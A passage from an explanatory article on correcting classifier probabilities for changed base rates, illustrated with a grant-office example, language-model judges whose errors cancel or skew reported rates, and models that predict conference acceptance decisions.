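The correction also helps the office opening a programme where half the applicants deserve a grant. With π = 0.3 and π′ = 0.5, it raises a 30% output to 50%. The model then accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants instead of 226, and its accuracy rises from 64% to 69%. Rebalancing the training data would have had the same effect and would have been the right choice here.

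The formula has several independent sources. Elkan proves an equivalent version for two classes. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, state it for any number of classes and already call it well known. King and Zeng give the version for logistic regression, which subtracts a constant from the intercept:

ln[((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (training prior / (1 − training prior))]

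For the balanced grant data, this is ln(7/3), the same 0.847. They write that epidemiologists usually credit the method to a 1979 paper by Prentice and Pyke, and econometricians to a 1977 paper by Manski and Lerman.

King and Zeng wanted the correction so that political scientists could collect less data. Their example has 303,814 observations of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them at war. A researcher could keep every war and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection. Without the correction, though, the model's probabilities of war would be far too high. If the sample had equal numbers of warring and peaceful pairs, a pair that the model gave a 50% chance of war would really have about a 0.34% chance.

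Their argument also explains why rebalancing helps more when an analyst is choosing which data to collect than when the data already exist. Each rare case carries more information than a common one, and each extra common case adds less information once the common cases outnumber the rare ones. They suggest that researchers who have to pay for common cases will seldom want more than about two to five for each rare one. The grant office already has all 700 rejections, so deleting 400 of them would save only computing time.

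Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, tested the correction on decision trees and 26 datasets. They trained on balanced classes and tested on the natural mix. Correcting the probabilities cut the error rate by a relative 10.6%, and the corrected trees did worse on only one dataset. Weiss and Provost also varied the rare class's share of the training data from 2% to 95%, applying the correction each time. Training on the natural mix generally gave a good error rate, and training on a balanced mix gave a good AUC. Because the training set's size was fixed, a more balanced set contained more rare cases, which may be why AUC improved.

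The correction matters most when the base rate is far from the training prior. Saerens and colleagues trained a neural network on artificial data with classes of equal size and tested it on nine class mixes. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, the correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. At 30% it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.0%, and at 50%, the same mix as in training, it made no difference.

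Analysts often do not know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from the unlabelled new cases. They start with the base rate in the training data as a guess, correct every probability to match it, and use the average of the corrected probabilities as the next guess, repeating until the guess stops changing. When the true share was 10%, the estimate was 14.7% and accuracy was 93.6%, close to the accuracy obtained with the true share. The method assumes label shift, so it can go wrong if the cases within each class have changed. It also needs a model whose original probabilities were reasonably accurate.

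Knowing the class shares in the training data may not be enough to correct the outputs either. *Finding rare objects and building pure samples* (2008) uses these shares as a stand-in for the prior built into the model, and warns that correcting the outputs is not equivalent to retraining on data with a different mix. A logistic regression that fits well takes its prior from the class shares, but a model that fits badly, or was trained with a strong penalty on large coefficients, may not. *Quasar and galaxy classification in Gaia Data Release 2* avoids this problem by estimating how the measurements are distributed within each class separately. The class sizes in the training data then don't affect the result, and the astronomers put in the real proportions at the end using Bayes' rule.

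## How can a model match the base rate and still misjudge many individuals?

With a training prior of about 41%, the grant office's classifier accepts the right number of applications, 300 of the 1,000. But about 135 of those 300 do not deserve a grant, and the classifier rejects about 135 others that do. The total is right because the two kinds of mistake are equal in number, but about 270 applicants get the wrong decision.

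### Errors that cancel

Each false accept adds one to the number of acceptances, and each false reject takes one away. The total is therefore wrong by the difference between them:

accepted cases − deserving cases = false accepts − false rejects

The number of wrong decisions is their sum:

wrong decisions = false accepts + false rejects

The three classifiers in the table use the same score and differ only in their training prior. The counts are averages, so some include half a case.

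| Training prior for acceptance | False accepts | False rejects | Difference | Total accepted | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (natural) | 62 | 191 | −129 | 171 | 253 |
| 41% (matches the base rate) | 134.5 | 134.5 | 0 | 300 | 269 |
| 50% (equal) | 216 | 93 | +123 | 423 | 309 |

The 41% classifier accepts exactly the right number of applications, but it makes 16 more mistakes than the original, whose acceptance rate is 13 points too low. Because the 41% classifier has a lower cut-off, it accepts about 56 more deserving applications and about 72 more undeserving ones. An office would therefore choose the 41% classifier if it compared acceptance rates, but the original if it compared accuracy.

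Some users, such as a pollster who sorts posts about a politician to find out what share are favourable, care only about the overall share, and the label on any one post hardly matters to them. Estimating such shares is called quantification. Sebastiani (2018) explains in *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* that most classifiers aim to keep the sum of false positives and false negatives small, while a good estimate of the share needs the two numbers to be close.

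dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*, give a simple example with 1,500 cases, of which 1,000 are positive. The classifier misses 170 positives and wrongly flags 170 negatives. It counts exactly 1,000 positives but is right about only 77% of the cases.

In practice, errors in opposite directions more often cancel only partly. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared a language model's verdicts on product recommendations with human labels. The model made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, so 24 verdicts were wrong, but the estimated rate was off by only 4 percentage points.

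### Three models that each accept 300 applications

A correct acceptance rate only loosely limits the number of mistakes a model can make. Suppose 300 of 1,000 applications deserve acceptance. Among models that accept 300 applications, the best makes no mistakes, while the worst accepts 300 undeserving applications, rejects all 300 deserving ones and so makes 600 mistakes.

The table compares three less extreme models. One picks 300 applications at random. Another is the grant classifier with its cut-off set to accept 300. The last has a better score, which puts the centres of the two groups two standard deviations apart instead of one.

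| Model | AUC | Deserving applications accepted | False accepts | False rejects | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.50 | 90 | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Grant classifier, centres 1 apart | 0.76 | 165.5 | 134.5 | 134.5 | 269 |
| Better score, centres 2 apart | 0.92 | 229.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 141 |

An official who saw only the totals could not tell these models apart, but a deserving applicant's chance of rejection is 70% under random choice, 45% under the grant classifier and 24% with the better score. When the acceptance rate matches the base rate, there are as many false accepts as false rejects, so the same percentages also give the share of accepted applications that do not deserve a grant.

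Changing the training prior moves the cut-off, and so the acceptance rate, but leaves the ranking of applications unchanged. The ranking determines how many of the top 300 applications deserve a grant, and therefore how many mistakes the model makes at that rate. To get from 269 mistakes to 141, the office would need better evidence about each application or a model that makes better use of the evidence it has.

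If a model has no useful evidence for telling applications apart, changing the prior cannot produce the right acceptance rate, because the model would accept either all 1,000 applications or none. The office could accept 300 only by choosing them at random.

### The errors cancel at one base rate only

The cancelling also depends on the mix of applicants. Tasche (2016), in *Does quantification without adjustments work?*, analyses classifiers on data like the office's, with two bell curves of equal width. Under label shift, a classifier's recall on each class stays fixed, and any imperfect classifier gives the right total at exactly one base rate. Tasche compares this to a broken clock, which is also right now and then. That base rate is:

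matching base rate = false accept rate / (false accept rate + false reject rate)

The false accept rate is the share of undeserving cases accepted, and the false reject rate is the share of deserving cases rejected. These rates are 19.2% and 44.8% for the 41% classifier, so it would accept the right total if 30% of applicants deserved a grant. The original classifier would do so at about 12%, and the fully rebalanced one at 50%. The next table shows how many of 1,000 applications each classifier would accept at different base rates.

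| Applications that deserve a grant | Accepted by the original | Accepted by the 41% classifier | Accepted by the rebalanced classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 116 | 228 | 347 |
| 300 | 171 | 300 | 423 |
| 500 | 226 | 372 | 500 |

dos Reis and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They trained a classifier to tell two species of mosquito apart from sensor recordings of their flight, then changed the proportions of the species. The error in the count was smallest at one mix and grew roughly in a straight line on either side of it, as the formula predicted.

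Tasche proves that a classifier's acceptance rate can never be further from the base rate than the larger of its two error rates. This limit is lowest when the two error rates are equal. For the grant data, full rebalancing has the advantage of making them equal, which gives a limit of 30.9 points. That protects against the worst case, but an office that knows its base rate is near 30% would do better with another cut-off.

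Some researchers have proposed training classifiers so that their errors cancel on the training data, which would let users estimate the base rate by counting the decisions. Tasche concludes that this works when the base rate in use is equal or very close to the training base rate, but then the user already has a good estimate of it.

### Drawing each decision at random

The lottery from earlier, which accepts each application with a chance equal to its predicted probability, also accepts about the right number in total. If the probabilities are calibrated, an application with probability p has a p × (1 − p) chance of becoming a false accept, because the office accepts it with chance p and it is undeserving with chance 1 − p. It has the same chance of becoming a false reject, so the two errors cancel on average for each application. The expected number of acceptances therefore equals the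 expected number of deserving applications, however the probabilities are spread.

The chance of a mistake on that application is the sum of the two:

chance of a mistake = 2 × p × (1 − p)

With a 50% threshold, the office would choose the likelier answer and be wrong with probability equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p. For an application with a 10% chance of deserving a grant, the random draw is wrong 18% of the time and the threshold 10% of the time. For one with a 30% chance, the figures are 42% and 30%. The random draw is never more accurate, because the larger of p and 1 − p is always at least one half. The two methods tie only when p is 0%, 50% or 100%.

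Over the 1,000 applications, the random draws lead to about 343 mistakes, 171 of each kind, compared with 253 for the 50% threshold. The 41% classifier is a fairer comparison because it also accepts 300, and it makes 269 mistakes, about 74 fewer than the random draws. The random draws also make the total less certain, because the number accepted varies from one set of draws to the next with a standard deviation of about 13. Roughly one time in three, it would fall outside the range from 287 to 313. An office that only wants to know how many applications deserve a grant can add up the probabilities, which gives the same 300 without the random variation.

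Random draws make more sense for producing a realistic set of decisions, as in a simulation of how a population behaves. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 language models on tasks that include predicting people's moves in economic games and their answers to personality surveys. They scored the models on predictions for each person and on whether the spread of predictions matched the spread of real answers.

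Models' ranks for matching the overall spread of human answers often differed from their ranks for predicting individuals. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, came 2nd of 20 on the overall spread and 18th on individuals. Claude Opus 4.6 came 9th on the spread and 3rd on individuals. Centaur-70B's answers had 93% of the variation in human answers, while those of the leading general-purpose models had only 53% to 70%. Predicting the most typical answer for everybody would produce such a narrow spread, much as a 50% threshold gives too few acceptances.

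A model can still do well at both. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 ranked in the top three on each. Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour, which improved their scores by 46% to 63% on the overall spread and by 4% to 12% on individuals. One explanation they offer is that matching the spread requires learning only how people generally respond in a situation, while individual accuracy requires learning how a particular person's traits affect the response.

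### An experiment with a language-model judge

Language models called judges now grade many of the answers that other language models give. A judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect is a classifier, and people often report its acceptance rate as the graded model's score. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) tested whether the balance of labels in a judge's prompt changes that rate.

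LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B answered questions about videos. LLaMA-3.1-8B then compared each answer with the reference answer and output "Yes" or "No", whichever it assigned the higher probability. Its prompt included four worked examples, each with a question, a correct answer, a model's answer and a verdict. The researchers used sets of examples in which one, two or three of the four verdicts were "Yes".

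They checked the judge on 200 answers from each of two question collections, NExT-QA, where correct answers are often several words long, and MSVD-QA, where they are mostly single words. The answers stayed the same while the worked examples in the judge's prompt changed, so only the prompt could affect the verdicts. Two people labelled every answer without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 85% of the NExT-QA answers and 86% of the MSVD-QA answers, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, settled the rest.

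The table shows the results, including those for two different sets of examples at 50%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The three models that accept 300 grant applications have kappas of 0, 0.36 and 0.66.

| Questions | "Yes" share in the examples | Judge's acceptance rate | Human acceptance rate | False accepts | False rejects | Wrong verdicts (of 200) | Kappa |
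|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 25% | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 63 | 0.36 |
| NExT-QA | 50% (set A) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 82 | 0.17 |
| NExT-QA | 50% (set B) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 69 | 0.30 |
| NExT-QA | 75% | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 73 | 0.19 |
| MSVD-QA | 25% | 64.0% | 63.5% | 31 | 30 | 61 | 0.34 |
| MSVD-QA | 50% (set A) | 61.5% | 63.5% | 35 | 39 | 74 | 0.21 |
| MSVD-QA | 50% (set B) | 66.0% | 63.5% | 32 | 27 | 59 | 0.35 |
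| MSVD-QA | 75% | 83.0% | 63.5% | 52 | 13 | 65 | 0.21 |

With balanced set A on NExT-QA, the judge's acceptance rate was within one point of the human rate, but 82 of its 200 verdicts were wrong. Accepting every answer would have produced 87 errors. With the Yes-heavy examples, the acceptance rate was almost 30 points too high, but only 73 verdicts were wrong. Choosing between the two prompts by acceptance rate would therefore have favored the one with more wrong verdicts.

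The judge made 13 more mistakes with one balanced set of examples than with the other on the same answers, so the choice of examples matters at least as much as the share labelled Yes. The gap of nine mistakes therefore does not show that Yes-heavy examples make a better judge. Agreement with people was low throughout, with kappa between 0.17 and 0.36, compared with about 0.69 between the two human labellers.

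The Yes-heavy examples inflated the reported score. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted 82% of answers with those examples and between 54% and 57% with the sets that were 25% and 50% Yes. A developer who happened to choose mostly Yes examples would have reported a score more than 25 points higher.

The No-heavy examples did not produce an equal drop. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting, so "Yes" examples push it further that way, while "No" examples must first overcome that lean. Their data only weakly support this explanation. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer NExT-QA answers than people did, and the researchers did not record the probabilities behind the verdicts, which would have allowed a direct test.

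The experiment also used only one skewed set of examples in each direction, and the same sets for both collections of questions. The Yes-heavy set had a different mix of question types, but the researchers think verdict balance is the likelier cause, partly because a single "Yes" example also raised acceptance compared with a single "No" example, by 5 points on NExT-QA and 7 on MSVD-QA. They tested only one small judge, and no mix more extreme than three to one.

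Worked examples in a prompt also differ from training labels because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. If they had worked like a training prior, the No-heavy set should have lowered the acceptance rate. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about the effects of rebalancing training data, though it is good evidence that a judge can have the right acceptance rate and still give unreliable verdicts. Models that predict whether a conference will accept a paper give a more direct test because they learn from rebalanced labels.

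High accuracy can hide the same weakness when one class is rare. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

A judge exactly at those limits, given 1,000 pieces of feedback of which 75 are invalid, would accept 888 valid pieces and 56 invalid ones. That makes 944 acceptances instead of the correct 925, so its acceptance rate would be about 2 points too high, and its accuracy would be about 91%. But it would also accept about three-quarters of the invalid feedback it is meant to reject.

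### Estimating the rate without correcting any decision

If a user wants only the rate, cancelling errors are harmless, and errors that do not cancel can often be allowed for. The user needs to know how often the classifier accepts deserving cases and how often it accepts undeserving ones. Each group contributes to the observed acceptance rate:

observed rate = true rate × accept recall + (1 − true rate) × false accept rate

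Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false accept rate) / (accept recall − false accept rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, named after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Tasche traces its use to at least the 1960s, and machine learning researchers also call it the adjusted count.

Suppose the grant office runs its original classifier on 1,000 applications to the new programme and does not know how many deserve a grant. The classifier accepts 226, or 22.6%. The office knows from past cases that it accepts 36.3% of deserving applications and 8.9% of undeserving ones. The estimate is:

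(22.6 − 8.9) / (36.3 − 8.9) = 13.7 / 27.4 = 50%

The estimate is exactly right, because 500 of the new applicants deserve a grant. But the classifier still rejects about 318 of them and accepts about 45 undeserving applicants. The office now knows to budget for about 500 grants, but the formula does not identify who should get them.

Researchers use this method on language models' verdicts. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian leanings, applies it to the rates that its automatic classifier reports. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges in general. In their example, a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its raw acceptance rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. A developer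 could therefore mistake a change in the judge's errors for an improvement in the model.

The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a language model to look for signs of vulnerability in 2,977 UK police incident logs. The model found some evidence of substance misuse in 12.8% of them. After the researchers used simulation to adjust for the mistakes that human reviewers had found, the estimate fell to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%.

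#### When the classifier is weak

The formula's denominator is the accept recall minus the false accept rate, which equals the Youden index from earlier, the sum of the two recalls minus one. A classifier that cannot distinguish between the classes has a Youden index of zero, so the formula divides by zero. When the index is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs.

For the original grant classifier the index is 0.274, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the estimate by 3.6 points. Suppose the office estimated the two recalls from 1,000 other labelled applications, of which 300 deserved a grant. Chance variation in those applications and in the new ones would give a 95% interval of about 36% to 64% around the estimate of 50%. The office would get an interval of about the same width by having experts properly assess 50 new applications chosen at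 random.

The NExT-QA judge with balanced set A has an index of only 0.17, so each one-point error becomes six points. A judge can be highly accurate and still have a low index. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it can hardly tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The judge at the limits that Jain and colleagues reported is 91% accurate, but its index is 0.21.

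A shortage of labelled cases can also make the corrected rates unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one dataset had only three labelled examples of the class needed to estimate the judge's reject recall. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were below zero, which is impossible. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the difference between two experimental conditions was 11.3 points according to an automatic scorer. The correction reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the researchers could not tell which condition had the higher rate.

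The formula is almost useless for very rare classes. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police reports of road crashes for mentions of pregnancy and harm to a fetus. If one report in 1,000 mentions the outcome and a classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about ten false flags for each real case. A tiny error in the estimated false accept rate then changes the corrected count by more than the number of real cases. The researchers applied the correction only to reports that had passed an earlier filter, where 78% were real cases.

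#### When the error rates change

The formula also assumes that the two recalls are the same for the new cases as for the old ones, which is the label shift condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a comparison can be badly wrong when this condition fails. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate. A third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers. Its Youden index was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma 3's.

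Gemma 3 trailed by 12.7 points in the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models with the same pair of recalls made the estimate worse, widening the gap to 33 points with an interval that excluded zero. Estimating recalls separately for each model removed this false confidence, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

Prediction-powered inference avoids the division. The analyst has people label a random sample of the new cases, compares their labels with the judge's verdicts, and subtracts the average gap from the judge's overall rate. That gap is false accepts minus false rejects, divided by the sample size. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, the Yes-heavy judge made 66 false accepts and 7 false rejects on 200 NExT-QA answers, so the correction would be 59/200, or 29.5 percentage points.

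Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for large samples this method's estimates vary less than those from the Rogan–Gladen formula. However, it needs new human labels for every population, while the Rogan–Gladen formula can reuse the two recalls if they stay stable. It also does not fully correct for a weak judge. In Fiedler's biology test, a refined version correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

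Jain and colleagues estimated every judge's recalls and every model's share of valid feedback together, from the verdicts of all 14 judges and human labels for a few of the models that had written feedback. With labels for five models, their largest error in estimating a model's share was 1.2 points, compared with 17.6 points for the worst single judge. They assumed that a judge's recalls do not vary much between the models it grades, which held well enough for their feedback task but failed in Fiedler's biology test.

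#### When the judge flags nothing

The formula works only if there is some signal. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, along with the automatic check meant to catch its faulty conversations. In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects.

When the observed rate is zero, the formula's numerator is minus the false accept rate, so the estimated defect rate is zero or below, whatever the true rate. If the check never flags anything, good or bad, the numerator and denominator are both zero and the estimate is undefined.

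If a check flags at least a few cases, the rate it gives can be corrected to estimate the true rate. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a check that catches 20% of defects and flags 10% of conversations. If it never flags a good conversation, the true defect rate is 50%. If it wrongly flags 5% of good conversations, the true rate is 33%. They had not measured how often their check flags good conversations, so they treat these figures as rough illustrations.

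The check reported no defects partly because of a design fault. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the scores of the language-model judge that read each conversation. The judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the check passed all 220. The designers could compare the notes with the check's results, but someone who sees only the reported defect rate of 0% cannot know that the notes exist. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such a reader cannot put any limit on the true rate without independent data from human reviewers.

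## What happened when models learned from equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers?

Konan and colleagues built models to predict conference decisions, and training them on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers removed most of the excess rejections. The model that did best on one conference's papers accepted 50.9% of a test set in which the conference had accepted half, but it was still wrong about almost a third of the papers. The grant office's situation is similar, because in both, rejection is the more common label and the evidence about each decision is weak.

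### The papers and their labels

Konan and colleagues trained the models to read a paper without its author names, affiliations, reviews or ratings, and to answer with one word, "Accept" or "Reject". The text models read the extracted text without the figures, and the vision models read screenshots of the pages. The main versions started from 7-billion-parameter models in Qwen2.5, a family of openly available language models. A model's acceptance probability is the probability it gives to "Accept" divided by the total it gives to the two words, and the model accepts a paper when this is at least 50%.

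One dataset came from ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its decisions on both accepted and rejected papers. It had 24,888 papers from 2020 to 2026, half of them accepted. The researchers left out 2024 because only the final published versions of that year's accepted papers were available. Even after they erased the names, the page layout revealed the decision. An older dataset they checked had a more obvious version of this problem. Every accepted paper showed its authors' names and almost no rejected paper did, so a classifier could have sorted them by checking for names.

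The other dataset had 83,656 papers from arXiv, a public archive of research. The archive does not record rejections, so the researchers inferred them. They labelled a paper accepted if its title matched a conference's published list, and an "implied reject" if it used a conference's template but appeared on no list. Some of these labels are probably wrong, since authors can change a title or use a template without submitting the paper.

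### Natural labels and equal labels

The researchers trained some models on the natural class mix, in which acceptances make up about 31% of the ICLR papers and 23% of the arXiv papers, and others on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. For the models trained on the natural mix, they also tried moving the decision threshold, using labelled papers kept back from training. The table shows accept recall minus reject recall in percentage points, so a negative number means that the model correctly classified a larger share of rejected papers than of accepted ones.

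| Training | ICLR, vision | ICLR, text | arXiv, vision | arXiv, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural labels | −9.2 | −34.5 | −43.0 | −49.8 |
| Natural labels, tuned threshold | −6.0 | +27.9 | −10.8 | +8.7 |
| Equal labels | +1.8 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −1.6 |

The same gap for the grant office is −54.8 points with natural labels and zero with equal ones, so three of the four natural-label models behaved roughly as Bayes' rule predicts. The exception was the ICLR vision model, which had a gap of 9 points. A classifier with two bell curves, a 31% training prior and the equal-label version's AUC of 0.74 would have a gap of more than 50. Konan and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the models' starting points do not account for it. Before fine-tuning, the text model accepted nearly every ICLR paper and the vision model accepted 72%, yet the text model ended up more biased towards rejection.

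The tuned threshold overshot badly for the ICLR text model, from −34.5 to +27.9. This can easily happen when tuning for accuracy, because accuracy changes little near its peak. On a half-and-half test set, the grant classifier is 69.1% accurate with a cut-off of 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.1, its recall gap is about +28 points, but its accuracy falls only to 67.8%. That 1.3-point difference is too small to detect reliably with a modest validation set.

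Konan and colleagues report recall gaps for every variant, but accuracy only for the models trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. The table therefore shows that balancing the labels evened out the two kinds of error, but not whether it made the models any better at judging individual papers.

Training on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers also failed to keep decisions balanced when the test papers came from a different source. The ICLR vision model accepted 35% of an arXiv test set in which half the papers were accepted, with an accept recall of 50% and a reject recall of 78%. When the researchers retuned its threshold on a small sample of arXiv papers, accept recall rose above 88%, reject recall fell below 40%, and accuracy did not change. Its AUC on arXiv papers was 0.72, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on the full arXiv set, and a better threshold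 could not have closed that gap.

### The right share and the wrong papers

The ICLR test set had 1,670 papers, about half of them accepted. The vision model trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers predicted acceptance for about 578 of the accepted papers and 272 of the rejected ones. Its total of about 850 predicted acceptances was only about 15 too high, but it misclassified about 529 papers.

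The vision model was most accurate on the papers that human reviewers had rated lowest and highest, and close to chance on those in the middle. It was also only modestly more accurate than much cruder methods. A logistic regression on features such as length, vocabulary and the number of references to figures was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the vision model.

Konan and colleagues ran general-purpose language models on the same task, asking each for a rating from 1 to 10 and a decision. They also ran coding agents, language models that can open and inspect files as they choose. All results in the table are for the ICLR test in which half the papers were accepted.

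| Model and input | Papers accepted | Accept recall | Reject recall | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperScorer, vision | 50.9% | 69% | 67% | 68.3% | 0.74 |
| PaperScorer, text | 46.7% | 63% | 69% | 66.0% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, vision | 50.1% | 67% | 65% | 65.6% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5, text | 50.2% | 65% | 64% | 64.4% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5, vision | 73.6% | 87% | 40% | 63.4% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, vision | 34.4% | 49% | 81% | 65.1% | 0.69 |
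| Claude Code agent, both | 26.6% | 38% | 85% | 61.2% | 0.71 |
| Codex agent, both | 10.0% | 15% | 95% | 55.3% | 0.67 |

Gemini 3 Flash accepted almost exactly half the papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro about a third, but their accuracy differed by only half a point. The Claude Code agent ranked papers better than every model in the table except the two PaperScorer models, but its accuracy was near the bottom because it rejected so many papers.

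Some of the acceptance rates near 50% come from tuning. The researchers used a small labelled sample to set a threshold on each general model's rating, and kept it when it raised accuracy. The results table does not mark these rows, but some can be identified from the rest of the paper. Gemini 3 Flash's own decisions accepted almost every paper, so its 50.1% acceptance rate must come from a tuned threshold. The GPT-5.5 vision row also uses a tuned threshold, which replaced a strong lean towards rejection with a strong lean towards acceptance.

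One likely reason for such swings is that language models use only some of the few steps on a 10-point rating scale. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three language models with human reviewers on 300 ICLR submissions and found that the models used a narrower part of the scale. If most papers get one of two or three ratings, moving the threshold by one step reverses the decision on a large share of them.

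### Prompts changed the rate and left accuracy at chance

Konan and colleagues also tried to correct the skew by rewording the prompt. Their standard prompt already said that ICLR accepts about 30% of papers, but the untrained Qwen2.5 text model accepted over 99% of them. Adding an instruction to be critical and to prefer rejection when uncertain raised its reject recall only from 0.9% to 4.3%. When the prompt included two examples of rejected papers, the model accepted only about 2.5%. Its accuracy was 50.2% with the standard prompt and 50.3% with the two examples.

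With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, accepted 50.4% of a balanced set of papers, which is almost exactly the right share. But it judged only 50.5% of the papers correctly, no better than chance. The prompt included page images, two examples of rejected papers and the critical instruction.

The direction of the skew depends on the set-up, and other research on language models as reviewers has found skews in both directions. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites four evaluations that found inflated scores. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two conferences. They told it to scrutinise weaknesses as carefully as strengths and gave it a reference paper for each possible rating. The model still rated weak papers more generously than people did, but its ratings of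 strong papers were closer to human ratings.

By contrast, *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that language models were too conservative when they wrote the whole metareview, the summary that accompanies a conference's decision. People who wrote metareviews with a language model's help accepted more papers than people who wrote without it. According to the study, this may be because lenient metareviewers use the tools more. *ReviewerToo* (2025) gave language models different reviewing personas and found that the permissive and critical ones disagreed sharply with the others.

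### At a real conference's acceptance rate

As with the grant office, the balanced test set hides how many papers the equal-label model would accept in practice. Of the papers in the researchers' natural-mix test set, 31.3% were acceptances. Out of 1,000 such papers, a model with the vision model's recalls of 69.2% and 67.4% would accept:

- 217 of the 313 that the conference accepted;
- 224 of the 687 that it rejected.

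The total is 441, or 44%, about 13 points above the true rate. For the same reason, the fully rebalanced grant classifier accepts 42% when 30% deserve it.

On ICLR papers with the natural mix of acceptances and rejections, Konan and colleagues found that the model was right 47% of the time when it predicted acceptance and 82% of the time when it predicted rejection. A paper that the model predicts will be accepted therefore has a better chance than the 31% average, but is still slightly more likely to be rejected than accepted.

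The model's accuracy on these papers was 65.6%, below the 68.7% it would have scored by rejecting every paper. The researchers also gave the vision model's prediction to a Claude Code agent reviewing 500 ICLR papers, 30% of which had been accepted. The agent's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, barely above the 70% it would have scored by rejecting all 500.

After correction, the model's probabilities were much more reliable than its decisions. Konan and colleagues scaled down the model's overconfidence and shifted its log-odds to match ICLR's acceptance rate, which an analyst could do for any rebalanced classifier. The calibration error fell from 0.127 to 0.023, and the average predicted probability was then 29.3%, close to the true rate of 31.3%. They deliberately left the decisions unchanged, so the model still accepts any paper whose corrected probability is at least ICLR's acceptance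 rate.

### How predictable are the decisions?

No model could predict every decision, because a second committee would often have decided differently. The organisers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, tested this in 2021 by sending 10% of submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of those papers, and about half of the accepted list would change if the review were run again, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023).

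Konan and colleagues turned this result into a ceiling on accuracy. They suppose that each paper has its own probability p of acceptance, and that each committee decides independently, like two tosses of the same weighted coin. The committees then disagree about a paper with probability 2p(1 − p), the formula that gave the error rate of random draws in the grant office. The average of p is the acceptance rate, which they take as 26%, and the average of 2p(1 − p) is 23%. Together these give the average of p²:

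average of p² = 0.26 − 0.23/2 = 0.145

They then assume that p follows a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and find the only curve with these two averages. A predictor that knew every paper's p would be right 83.3% of the time at the natural acceptance rate and 80.2% of the time on a test set where half the papers were accepted. The second figure is the one to compare with the vision model's 68.3%.

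The researchers call 80.2% a soft reference point, and it is less reliable than it looks because the acceptance and disagreement rates used to calculate it come from different groups of papers. Huang (2026) points out in *The Review Lottery* that the 882 papers in the experiment include 118 withdrawn papers, on which the committees could not disagree. The acceptance rate was 22.7% and the disagreement rate 23.0% among all 882 papers, compared with 26.2% and 26.6% among the 764 with decisions. The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 79% with the first pair of rates and 76% with the second. The second pair suits the ICLR test better because that dataset also excludes withdrawn papers.

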